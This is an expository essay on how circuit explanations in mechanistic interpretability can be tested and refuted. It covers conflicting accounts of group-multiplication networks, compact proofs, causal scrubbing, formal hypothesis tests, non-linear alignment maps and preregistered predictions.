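A pass under one setting is weak evidence for a circuit claim. Suppose that a true claim passes under 80% of reasonable settings and a false one under 30% (invented figures). If a researcher chooses one setting in advance, a pass is about 2.7 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If the researcher tries five settings and reports any pass, and the results are independent, a true claim almost always gets at least one pass and a false claim gets one 83% of the time, so a reported pass is only about 1.2 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one.

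A failure is also weaker evidence against a claim when critics search several settings for it. With one setting chosen in advance, a failure is 3.5 times as likely for a false claim as for a true one. If critics can try five settings and report any failure, it is only about 1.5 times as likely.

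## What happens when two circuit stories about one network conflict?

Two research teams can study the same task in the same type of network and publish conflicting stories, each of which has passed its own tests. This happened with small networks trained to multiply elements of a finite group.

A group is a collection of things that combine in pairs to give another member of the collection. Mathematicians call this combining "multiplication". One member must change nothing, every member must have a member that undoes it, and the way you bracket a longer chain must not matter. The shuffles of a row of cards form a group. If the row is 1 2 3 4, swapping the first and third cards and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3, which a single shuffle could have produced. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1, so the order matters.

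Both teams concentrated on the 120 shuffles of five cards. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as both combined. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron stores a number for every shuffle in each input position. It adds the numbers for the two shuffles it receives and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. These outputs raise or lower the logits of the 120 possible answers. The networks first memorise their training pairs and only much later answer other pairs correctly, so they must eventually learn something general.

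### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A matrix representation assigns each member of a group a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. In this story, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores every candidate answer by how well its matrix matches the product.

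Rotations illustrate the scoring. Each rotation has a 2 × 2 matrix, and a candidate's score is twice the cosine of the angle between it and the correct rotation. If the inputs are rotations of 90° and 60°, the correct rotation is 150°, which scores 2 cos 0° = 2. A candidate of 90° is 60° away, so it scores 2 cos 60° = 1.

Their evidence looked strong. In the network they studied most closely, scores calculated from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. They could also recover the product matrix almost exactly from the hidden activations. Removing the main representation's product matrix from those activations raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for uniform guessing. Removing the parts that corresponded to the separate input matrices made no difference. They examined networks trained on seven groups and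 concluded that all the networks used this algorithm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup and reached a different conclusion, based on cosets. A coset is the set formed by combining each member of a subgroup, such as all the shuffles that leave a given card in place, with the same fixed shuffle. For example, the 24 shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 1 form a coset.

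One of their neurons might check whether the combined shuffle belongs to that coset. It would store these numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the earlier shuffle moves the card from place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If the later shuffle moves the card from this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only when both shuffles involve the same intermediate place, which happens when the card travels from 5 to 1. A nonzero sum means it doesn't. A negative sum produces no output, so a partner neuron with reversed signs has to detect those cases. An active neuron therefore rules out 24 answers, and neurons covering all 25 combinations of start and end place can narrow the answer to one shuffle.

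Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five-card shuffles and 100 on six-card shuffles. For over 99.2% of the neurons, grouping the shuffles into some subgroup's cosets reduced the variation in the neuron's values, usually to almost nothing. When they removed the neurons that did not fit this pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-card networks.

They also changed the network in ways that should either break or preserve the cancellation. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should do no harm. Replacing the neurons' cut-off at zero with an absolute value should help, because each neuron would then respond to negative sums too. All these predictions held, and Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix story did not predict the improvement from the absolute value. They found no sign of matrix multiplication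 beyond the simplest case, which tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrices would also appear in a network that used cosets. For instance, counting the cosets that a candidate shares with the true answer gives scores that correlate with the matrix scores.

### A story that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the neurons had both properties. For example, if the corners of a tetrahedron are numbered from 1 to 4, each shuffle of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves corners onto corners. A matrix describes that movement. For a chosen corner and a fixed direction in space, the neuron's number for a shuffle is how far along that direction the corner lies after the movement.

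This number comes from the entries of the matrix, as the matrix story requires. It also depends only on where the corner lands, so it is the same for every shuffle in a coset. With five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that any set of stored numbers with both properties must have this form, so the two teams' observations about single neurons were compatible.

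The two stories were vague about how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that the neurons "calculate" the product matrix but did not explain how, so "calculate" is what Craver calls a filler term. Recovering the matrix from the activations shows that they contain this information, but a network could produce it without multiplying matrices. The coset story allows any numbers that cancel in the right cases, even if they also nearly cancel in the wrong cases, which would make the network fail. In Wu and colleagues' more specific account, the simplest circuit for five cards has 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of points, and they all use the same direction.

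Their account also explains why networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common one needs a set of only 5 points, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Since 53 is prime, the numbers modulo 53 form a group with no subgroups that could provide useful cosets. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

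| Change to the network | Five-card shuffles | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction in both sets of networks, even though the coset story can't be true of the second set, so passing these tests was weak evidence for cosets. Absolute values reduced the loss in both cases, and Wu and colleagues' account explains why without a coset switch. A neuron's output equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value. The half-input terms cancel when the network adds its neurons together, so using absolute values roughly doubles the activations, which lowers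 the loss of a network that already answers correctly.

Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for continuous review of published findings, and they blame it on inconsistent methods. Inconsistent methods seem to explain only part of it, since the teams used the same task and architecture. A bigger problem was that most of the teams' tests could not distinguish one story from the other.

Later theory supports part of the combined account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (one that does not break down into smaller ones). They also proved that the neuron's weights take a simple form that Wu and colleagues had observed. But the proof covers networks that square each neuron's input and are trained on every pair. These two results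 also do not by themselves imply that neurons are constant on cosets.

### Turning a story into a proof

Wu and colleagues also tested the stories by using them to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. The method has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the story exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's logit leads the best wrong answer's in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the difference between the two networks could reduce this lead.
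4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network, and differences in the real network's logits could cut that lead by at most 6. Then the real network must get this pair right. If they could cut the lead by 12, the pair doesn't count towards the guarantee, although the real network may well answer it correctly.

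The guarantee holds even if the circuit story is false. If the idealised network matches the real one poorly, the possible reduction in accuracy is large and the guaranteed accuracy falls towards 0%.

This removes several of the auxiliary assumptions that people blame when a causal test fails. Nobody replaces an activation in the real network, so there is no ablation to choose and nothing for other components to compensate for. The guarantee covers all 14,400 input pairs, so a failure can't be blamed on the sample of prompts. Wu and colleagues tried several settings when fitting their story to each network and kept the best result, but this is harmless because every guarantee is valid, including the highest.

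Running the network on every pair would remove the same assumptions and give its exact accuracy without any story. A proof is evidence for a story only if the story makes the check cheaper. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network treats all input pairs alike, so one run is enough to check its lead. Their proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. (These times leave out the work of fitting the story to the network.)

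They trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. The coset story guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier story alone. Their own story guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but the average guarantee across all 100 was only 50.4%. A different 45 did not fit the story, either because their neurons used different directions or because some pairs of points had no neuron. The average for the other 55 was 91.7%, so the 45 that did not fit added almost nothing to the overall average. All 100 networks had passed the earlier checks for both matrices and cosets, so the proofs exposed a gap in the story that those checks had missed.

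But a guarantee of 0% does not refute a story. A defender of the coset story can say that the proof made needlessly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the story left unspecified, and Wu and colleagues accept that this is possible. They suggest using proofs alongside causal interventions, because a tight guarantee is strong evidence for a story, while a failed intervention may be strong evidence against one. The choice of metric also remains an issue, since their attempts to prove a limit on the loss instead of the accuracy gave nothing meaningful.

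The main drawback is the labour involved. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced the method on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. It found that a key obstacle is the build-up of small, patternless errors, because a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers wrote the earlier proofs by hand, and that the difficulty of doing this is the main bottleneck for larger models. For a task like IOI, someone would also have to define exactly which sentences the guarantee covers.

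### When thousands of stories pass

The group stories turned out to be largely compatible, but others are not. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for incompatible stories that meet the same standards. They trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. Several algorithms do this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether A is true without B, or B without A.

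Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with everything else deleted and kept those that gave the correct output for every input. Then they looked for logic gates (such as AND or OR) that matched the neurons' activations. One neuron can match several gates. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if activations above 0.3 count as "true", but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7.

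They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 stories in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could carry out its steps. An algorithm passed if the network responded to swapped activations exactly as the algorithm implied. They tried only two algorithms, but both passed, and there were 159 ways in total to place them in the network.

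As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of stories rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. These figures leave out networks where the search found nothing. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but no network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Such small networks may allow unusually many explanations, since XOR has only four basic inputs. So Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

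Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a more limited version of the problem in three language models of one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that depend on two facts, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the country could make the model prefer "France" to "Paris", and patching of this kind worked in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons in each case. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. These results count against claiming that one particular set of neurons is indispensable, although two different sets don't amount to two full rival stories.

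Here several stories pass their tests, whereas the Duhem–Quine problem starts with a failed test that defenders can excuse. Checking the auxiliary assumptions more carefully won't show which story is right, because the stories can all pass even when every assumption is true. Researchers need a test on which the stories predict different results. The Duhem–Quine problem can then arise, since supporters of the losing story can blame that test.

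### Requiring more, or settling for what works

When several circuit stories fit the same network, one response is to add criteria until only one story remains. Simplicity is an obvious one, but Méloux and colleagues found that it still left more than one story in their experiments. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one.

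Further interventions can help resolve such conflicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers the case that Wang and colleagues raised, a network with two parallel pathways, A and B, that can each do the task alone. Adding interventions on single components leaves only one possible explanation in this case. If A were the whole mechanism, removing it from the full network would destroy the behaviour, but the behaviour continues because B still produces it.

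Yavuz used an extra test to separate two stories about 12 selected neurons in a small language model. Setting these neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons might have carried information about the particular question, or they might have supplied a constant signal that the model needs for any such question. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed, which favours the constant signal.

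Another criterion is whether a story yields a short, tight proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, values proofs because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. Proofs favoured one of the three group stories, but more than one story about a network could meet this criterion.

Some differing stories also do not conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so a circuit can have several interpretations. A story about logic gates and one about individual weights can both be true. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by counting stories as incompatible only if they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way.

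The other response is to accept any story that lets us predict and control the network well enough. Méloux and colleagues note a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If two circuit stories agreed about every input and every intervention, choosing between them would make no practical difference.

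Circuit stories that pass the same tests usually still differ on cases the tests don't cover. In the network with two pathways, A and B, the story that mentions only A may predict the ordinary outputs perfectly. But if the behaviour is dangerous and an engineer disables A to stop it, B will still produce it. Anyone who accepts a story because it works should therefore specify which outputs and effects of interventions it has to predict, and how accurately. Otherwise the claim that a story works "well enough" is as hard to refute as the claim that a component "contributes to" a behaviour.

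## Does writing the story as a formal hypothesis make it refutable?

A circuit story told in words can change its meaning between tests. "Name movers output the remaining name" could refer to three particular heads, every head that behaves like them, or the connections between them. Researchers can try to prevent this by writing the story precisely enough for a program to work out which interventions should leave the network's behaviour unchanged, and then carry them out. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, introduced a procedure for this.

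### From a sentence to a set of swaps

The researcher first draws the network's computation as a graph, with boxes for components and arrows for the information passing between them. They may split or merge boxes as long as the graph still gives the same output as the network on every input. They then draw a simpler graph for the story, in which each box computes something a person can understand, and match each of its boxes to one in the network's graph. Under the hypothesis, any unmatched part of the network is irrelevant to the behaviour.

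Redwood Research's example, slightly adapted, is a network that receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. In the story, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines their results. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Pick an input to score, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".
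2. Pick another input at random for which the story gives D the same result, such as (8, 0, 4). Here A should find a number above 3 and B should not.
3. Run A on a first number from any input where it is above 3, such as 4. Take the other two numbers A receives from a random input, since they shouldn't matter to A.
4. Do the same for B, with a second number of 3 or less, such as 2.
5. Run C on a random input.
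6. Pass all these activations to D and compare the network's answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

D now receives fragments of several unrelated inputs. If the story is true, the network should still answer "yes". The program repeats this for many inputs and calculates

share recovered = (scrubbed score − shuffled score) / (normal score − shuffled score)

The shuffled score is what the network gets when its outputs are matched at random with the right answers for other inputs.

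Suppose the three numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and the network works exactly as the story describes. The story then recovers 100%. Under a false story in which only the first number matters, the program can run B on random inputs. The network still answers correctly whenever the first number is above 3, which happens 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it answers "yes" with probability 0.6, whatever the second number was, and is right 52% of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 80.8%, compared with 73.1% for shuffled answers, so the false story recovers only 29%.

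The story determines the ablations here, so the researcher doesn't choose them, and the replacement values always come from real inputs instead of zeros or averages. The program can't test "Part B contributes to the answer" until someone decides what B computes and where its output goes.

### A bracket checker

Redwood Research first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that it had already studied by other means. The transformer classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". Redwood's informal story was that the network scans the string from right to left, keeping track of the nesting depth. In this story, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and head 2.1 checks that the depth never becomes negative.

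| Version of the story | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The three heads make these checks | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket opens | 93% |
| As above, plus where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| As the second row, plus where head 2.1 gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

Evidence from outside the test supported the revision that raised the score to 93%. In earlier measurements, head 2.0 had pushed towards "unbalanced" on strings that began with a closing bracket, even when they had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The revised story therefore correctly predicted a higher score. But the team could not have learned from the original 88% alone that a check was missing.

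The version that scored 84% also started lower, at 77%. It originally assumed that one first-layer head attends only to the current bracket and later ones. The team measured how much attention this head gives to earlier brackets and corrected the story to match, which is again better than adjusting the story until the score rises.

Scores fell as the claims became more detailed, because a more detailed claim permits more swaps. The last version can combine pieces of 51 inputs in a single run. Its score of 72% is hard to interpret. Since 26% of the test strings balanced, a program that always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network's loss was higher, at 1.22, even though it was right 82% of the time, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The network's probabilities are very close to 0 or 1, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss.

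### Induction heads, revised five times

A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, applied the method to two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one, and the information it moves is called a value. In the usual story, when the text has mentioned "Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", the query represents the current token, "urs". The key at the earlier "ley" represents the token just before it, also "urs", which a previous-token head in the first layer copied there. The value represents "ley" itself.

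The researchers tested this on text where induction was likely to help. Running the two heads on unrelated text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and they scored each version of the story by how much of this 0.053 increase it reversed.

| Version | What the story allows | Gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Only the sources described above | 35% |
| 1 | Also the average attention that first-layer heads pay to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
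| 2 | Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 76% |
| 3 | Four first-layer heads run normally when forming queries and keys | 91% |
| 4 | As version 2, but for queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
| 5 | As version 4, plus some cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 89% |

The original story did worse as a whole than any of its parts did alone. Restricting only the values restored 90% of the gap, only the keys 79%, and only the queries 51%.

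Some revisions made predictions, while others were mostly fitted to the score. Version 2 had some independent support, since earlier work had suggested that induction heads match more than one token. But the researchers chose three positions based on the score, after trying several sets and keeping the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect. Version 3 mainly withdrew claims. It let four heads work as usual, so the score was very likely to rise, and the researchers were unhappy with how little it specified.

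Version 4 was riskier. The researchers noticed that three of the heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy of a token carries the same information as the token itself, so the heads should work equally well if they attended only to the current position. When the researchers imposed this on the queries alone, they restored 97% of the gap, compared with 98% when the heads ran normally. A large drop would have counted against the explanation.

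Version 5 added a list of cases, such as tokens that follow "a" or a quotation mark, that the researchers had found by looking at attention patterns. They concede that the list is somewhat wrong and say they used the score to guide their revisions. They report no score for the final version on held-out text. The 89% is therefore better evidence that a story this complex can fit these two heads than that this particular story is right.

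### Which version did the words mean?

The 35% clearly counts against the original formal hypothesis. It counts against "induction heads copy what followed last time" only if the formal hypothesis is a fair translation of that sentence, which is a further auxiliary assumption.

Some of the original induction-head paper's authors guessed in advance how well the simple version would score, and they were roughly right. They evidently didn't think that accepting the story committed them to predicting a high score for this version.

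Small choices in translating a claim into a formal hypothesis can change the result. For the bracket checker, the claim "head 2.1 gets the nesting depth from each position" doesn't specify how to swap the activation at a position, which is a sum of several components' outputs. The program can take the whole sum from one substitute input or take different parts of it from different inputs. The first method gave the 77% mentioned above. The second gave 84%, even though it permits more swaps and should be harder to pass. Redwood's researchers concluded that the gain was not legitimate, because mixing the parts had diluted stray signals that would otherwise have made the head treat balanced strings as unbalanced.

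Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI paper, translated its circuit diagram into a formal hypothesis and had to decide how to treat the MLP layers, which the paper had not studied. In the first experiment, Variengien let all the MLP layers work normally on every path. This tests the paper's claim about attention heads but leaves much of the network outside the test. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the causal scrubbing post, later described the IOI results as "mediocre". Someone defending the circuit could reply that its diagram was a summary, not a complete list of paths.

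That reply is worth testing if the defender supplies another translation that permits about as many swaps, and if the defender predicts its score before running the test. A translation that permits fewer swaps will usually score higher whether or not the story is true.

### Passing by leaving things out

The loosest translation is a single box for the entire network, labelled "works out whether the brackets balance". It only allows swapping the network's final outputs between strings with the same answer. Redwood's team ran this as a baseline and, as expected, it recovered 100%. The claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense, since it would fail if the network gave wrong answers, but it rules out nothing about how the network works inside.

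More detailed hypotheses can also pass when they are wrong. The program uses a box's label only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. "The first number is above 3" and "the first number is 3 or less" sort the inputs into the same two groups, so a researcher who mixed up the two labels would get the same score. Mixing up any two features that always occur together in the data would also leave the score unchanged.

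Omissions can also cancel out. Redwood Research gives the IOI circuit's negative name movers as an example of a possible cause. To use invented numbers, if the known name movers add 3 to the logit difference, some undiscovered heads add 1, and the negative heads subtract 1, the total is 3. Scrubbing with a hypothesis that includes only the known name movers removes the effects of the other two groups and still gives 3, or 100% of the original. The suggested remedy is to let a critic add detail to the hypothesis. Putting the negative heads back would reduce the logit difference to 2 and show that something else was missing. Redwood's researchers have not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that represent the network in incompatible ways.

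The method also had no pass mark. The program makes only swaps that the story implies are perfectly harmless, yet the researchers accept stories with imperfect scores, an inconsistency that Redwood Research acknowledges. In a comment a few months later, Shlegeris admitted to being "pretty confused" about what the scores meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but Shlegeris could not tell whether the lower scores came from mostly correct explanations or nearly useless ones. These disappointing results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Another researcher replied that the accepted explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had done quite well on the same kind of test, so low scores are not inevitable.

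### Tests with a pass mark

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) sets explicit pass marks for three properties that an ideal circuit should have, and uses a 5% significance level throughout.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. The circuit passes unless the data show that its share of wins lies outside 40% to 60%.
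- **Independence.** After the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's. If they do, something relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing most irrelevant ones. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

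They tested six circuits. Two came from networks compiled with Tracr, so the correct circuit was known. The other four were the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a "greater-than" circuit that completes a range of years, and a "docstring" circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's description.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
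|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Same performance | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's pass is doubtful. The paper's main results list the circuit as passing, but an appendix reports that only the induction and compiled circuits are minimal, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

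Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes when the data don't show a fault, and with too little data even a bad circuit can pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The induction dataset had only 40 text sequences, so the circuit may have passed the independence test partly because there was too little data.

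A precise test may also measure something other than what people care about. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's and ignores the size of the gap. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 lower than the model's on every prompt would fail, while one whose logit difference was 3 higher on half the prompts and 3 lower on the rest would pass. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a poor approximation.

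Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests that compared each circuit with random ones, and all four discovered circuits did well in some of them. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But many of their connections were unnecessary, since the researchers could remove about 20% from the IOI circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

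Like a faithfulness score, none of these tests uses the circuit story, so they can't show what each component does.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo and colleagues, 2024) treats the story itself as a series of steps and sets out conditions, or axioms, that the steps should satisfy within a stated margin of error. Each step must agree closely with the corresponding part of the network. The steps must also agree when run in sequence, because small errors can add up. If ten steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Under another axiom, replacing the network's early steps with the story's version of them should barely change the final output.

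Checking each step separately shows which one went wrong, which makes it harder to blame a failure on some unspecified part of the story. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary for a valid interpretation but perhaps not sufficient. They also criticise the usual way of testing causal abstraction, another formal approach, because it doesn't directly check whether the network's internal representations match those in the story.

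### When any network matches any algorithm

In causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. To make the corresponding change, researchers need an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested a simple algorithm for the IOI task. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other name. For "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the giver was named second, so the answer is "Juana". If researchers replace the variable's value with the one from a sentence where the giver was named first, the algorithm's answer changes to "Kristi".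 They make the matching swap in the network and check whether its answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network and the algorithm agree after these swaps.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, any network can be perfectly aligned with any algorithm for the same task if the alignment map can be any reversible function. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. The network must have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task.

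The proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. It converts an activation into a new list of numbers, some of which represent the algorithm's variable. Swapping those numbers between two sentences usually creates a combination that no single sentence produces. If the map is unrestricted, a researcher can choose one that converts each such combination back into an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The network's output then matches the algorithm's after every swap, even if the network normally computes nothing like the algorithm.

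The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and finding it could be impossible in practice. So Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia language models and scored them on held-out examples. The maps reached 100% on the IOI task even for untrained models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with small trained models that cannot do the task, though less accurately. The search failed for one algorithm in a different task, which stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their most flexible map still not being powerful enough.

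Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem. This assumes that a network stores each piece of information along directions in its activations, so that a map can find the information by rotating the activations but can't compute new answers from them. With linear maps, only the fully trained version of the largest IOI model came close to perfect agreement, and the agreement rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also restricts its maps to linear functions and limits how much they can stretch an activation.

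The linear assumption is reasonable for language models but not certain. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses causally. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store information non-linearly, so the assumption doesn't hold for all neural networks.

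This gives the defender of a failed story a new excuse, that the variable is there but the network encodes it non-linearly. A more powerful map will probably make the story fit, but that fit is no evidence for the story if the same kind of map also succeeds on a network with random weights. Lan and colleagues conclude that an audit should examine the assumptions behind a causal abstraction as well as its score.

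Even perfect agreement under a reasonable map leaves part of a circuit claim open, because it doesn't establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning*, 2026). To establish that, the researcher also has to divide the network's variables into separate blocks and match each block to one variable in the algorithm.

### What happens to the excuses

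A formal hypothesis rules out excuses that rely on an incomplete claim. After testing a graph with causal scrubbing, a researcher can't say they meant a different ablation, because the graph determines which activations are swapped. They also can't switch between defending a list of heads and defending the connections between them, because the graph specifies both.

Researchers can still blame a failed test on the metric, the prompts or the pass mark, but other people can now see those choices and change them one at a time. For example, the bracket checker's final version looks better by accuracy than by loss, and anyone with the code can compare the two. Researchers can also blame unnatural activations, since combining pieces from 51 real inputs may create a state that no single input would produce.

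Writing a claim formally allows new excuses about the translation: that the graph doesn't capture the original sentence, that the program should have swapped certain activations together, or that the alignment map was too simple. Any of these can be correct, as the revised bracket hypothesis shows. They are much less convincing from someone who had already agreed that the formal version expressed what they meant. The 35% score for induction heads refutes the simple hypothesis for anyone who had agreed to its formal version, but the people who guessed the score in advance apparently had not.

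## Which research practices let a false circuit claim fail?

When many published findings in psychology failed to replicate, psychologists responded by registering their predictions before collecting data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that interpretability researchers build similar safeguards. Several groups have proposed or tried some, and each removes a different obstacle to refuting a false circuit claim.

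### Committing to a result in advance

A researcher who names the metric, threshold and prompts before a test can't quietly change them after it fails. A good example is the Mechanistic Validity project's condition that the layer 8 MLP must beat random vectors by 0.10 in at least two of three repetitions.

Requiring two successes instead of one makes an irrelevant component less likely to pass. Suppose such a component had a 20% chance of clearing the margin in each of the three repetitions. It would pass 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time if one success were enough, but 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10% of the time if two were required.

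*Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, the page with this condition, also covers conflicts between methods. If two methods pick out circuits with almost nothing in common, the researcher has to say which method's result would refute the claim. Otherwise they can wait for the results and pick the method that supports the claim. Mechanistic Validity last updated its framework in May 2026. The page has no named author and gives no result for the test. It also has no dated registration, so outsiders can't check that anyone committed to the condition beforehand.

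### A study whose predictions failed

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) wrote down an expected accuracy for each of 12 tasks before running any experiments. The study is about function vectors, not circuits. Nadaf computed each vector by subtracting a model's average activations on prompts without worked examples from its average on prompts with them. Here are five of the tasks, across six models.

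| Task | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 35–55% | 82–98% |
| Plural | 30–50% | 85–100% |
| Put a word in capitals | 0–5% | 3–9% on two models, 41–87% on four |
| Give the first letter | 5–20% | 36–78% |
| Reverse a word | 0–8% | 3–39% |

Nadaf reports that the predictions for capitals and first letters were falsified. Nadaf suggests that models this large learn such operations as patterns over tokens, not as step-by-step procedures, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. Nadaf also writes that reversing words "behaved as predicted", although the 39% result is almost five times the top of the predicted range. Readers can see the mismatch because the paper gives the range. On the base Llama model, results for only two of the nine tasks where steering worked fell within their predicted ranges.

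The study's main hypothesis had no such numbers. It concerned the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token ranks highest there. Nadaf writes of this hypothesis, "We were wrong," but the paper states it in two opposite ways. The abstract says the lens was expected to fail wherever steering fails, while a later section says it was expected to find the answer there. Steering failed in four of the 72 combinations of task and model, and the lens found the answer in three of those four, which counts against the abstract's version and mostly supports the later one.

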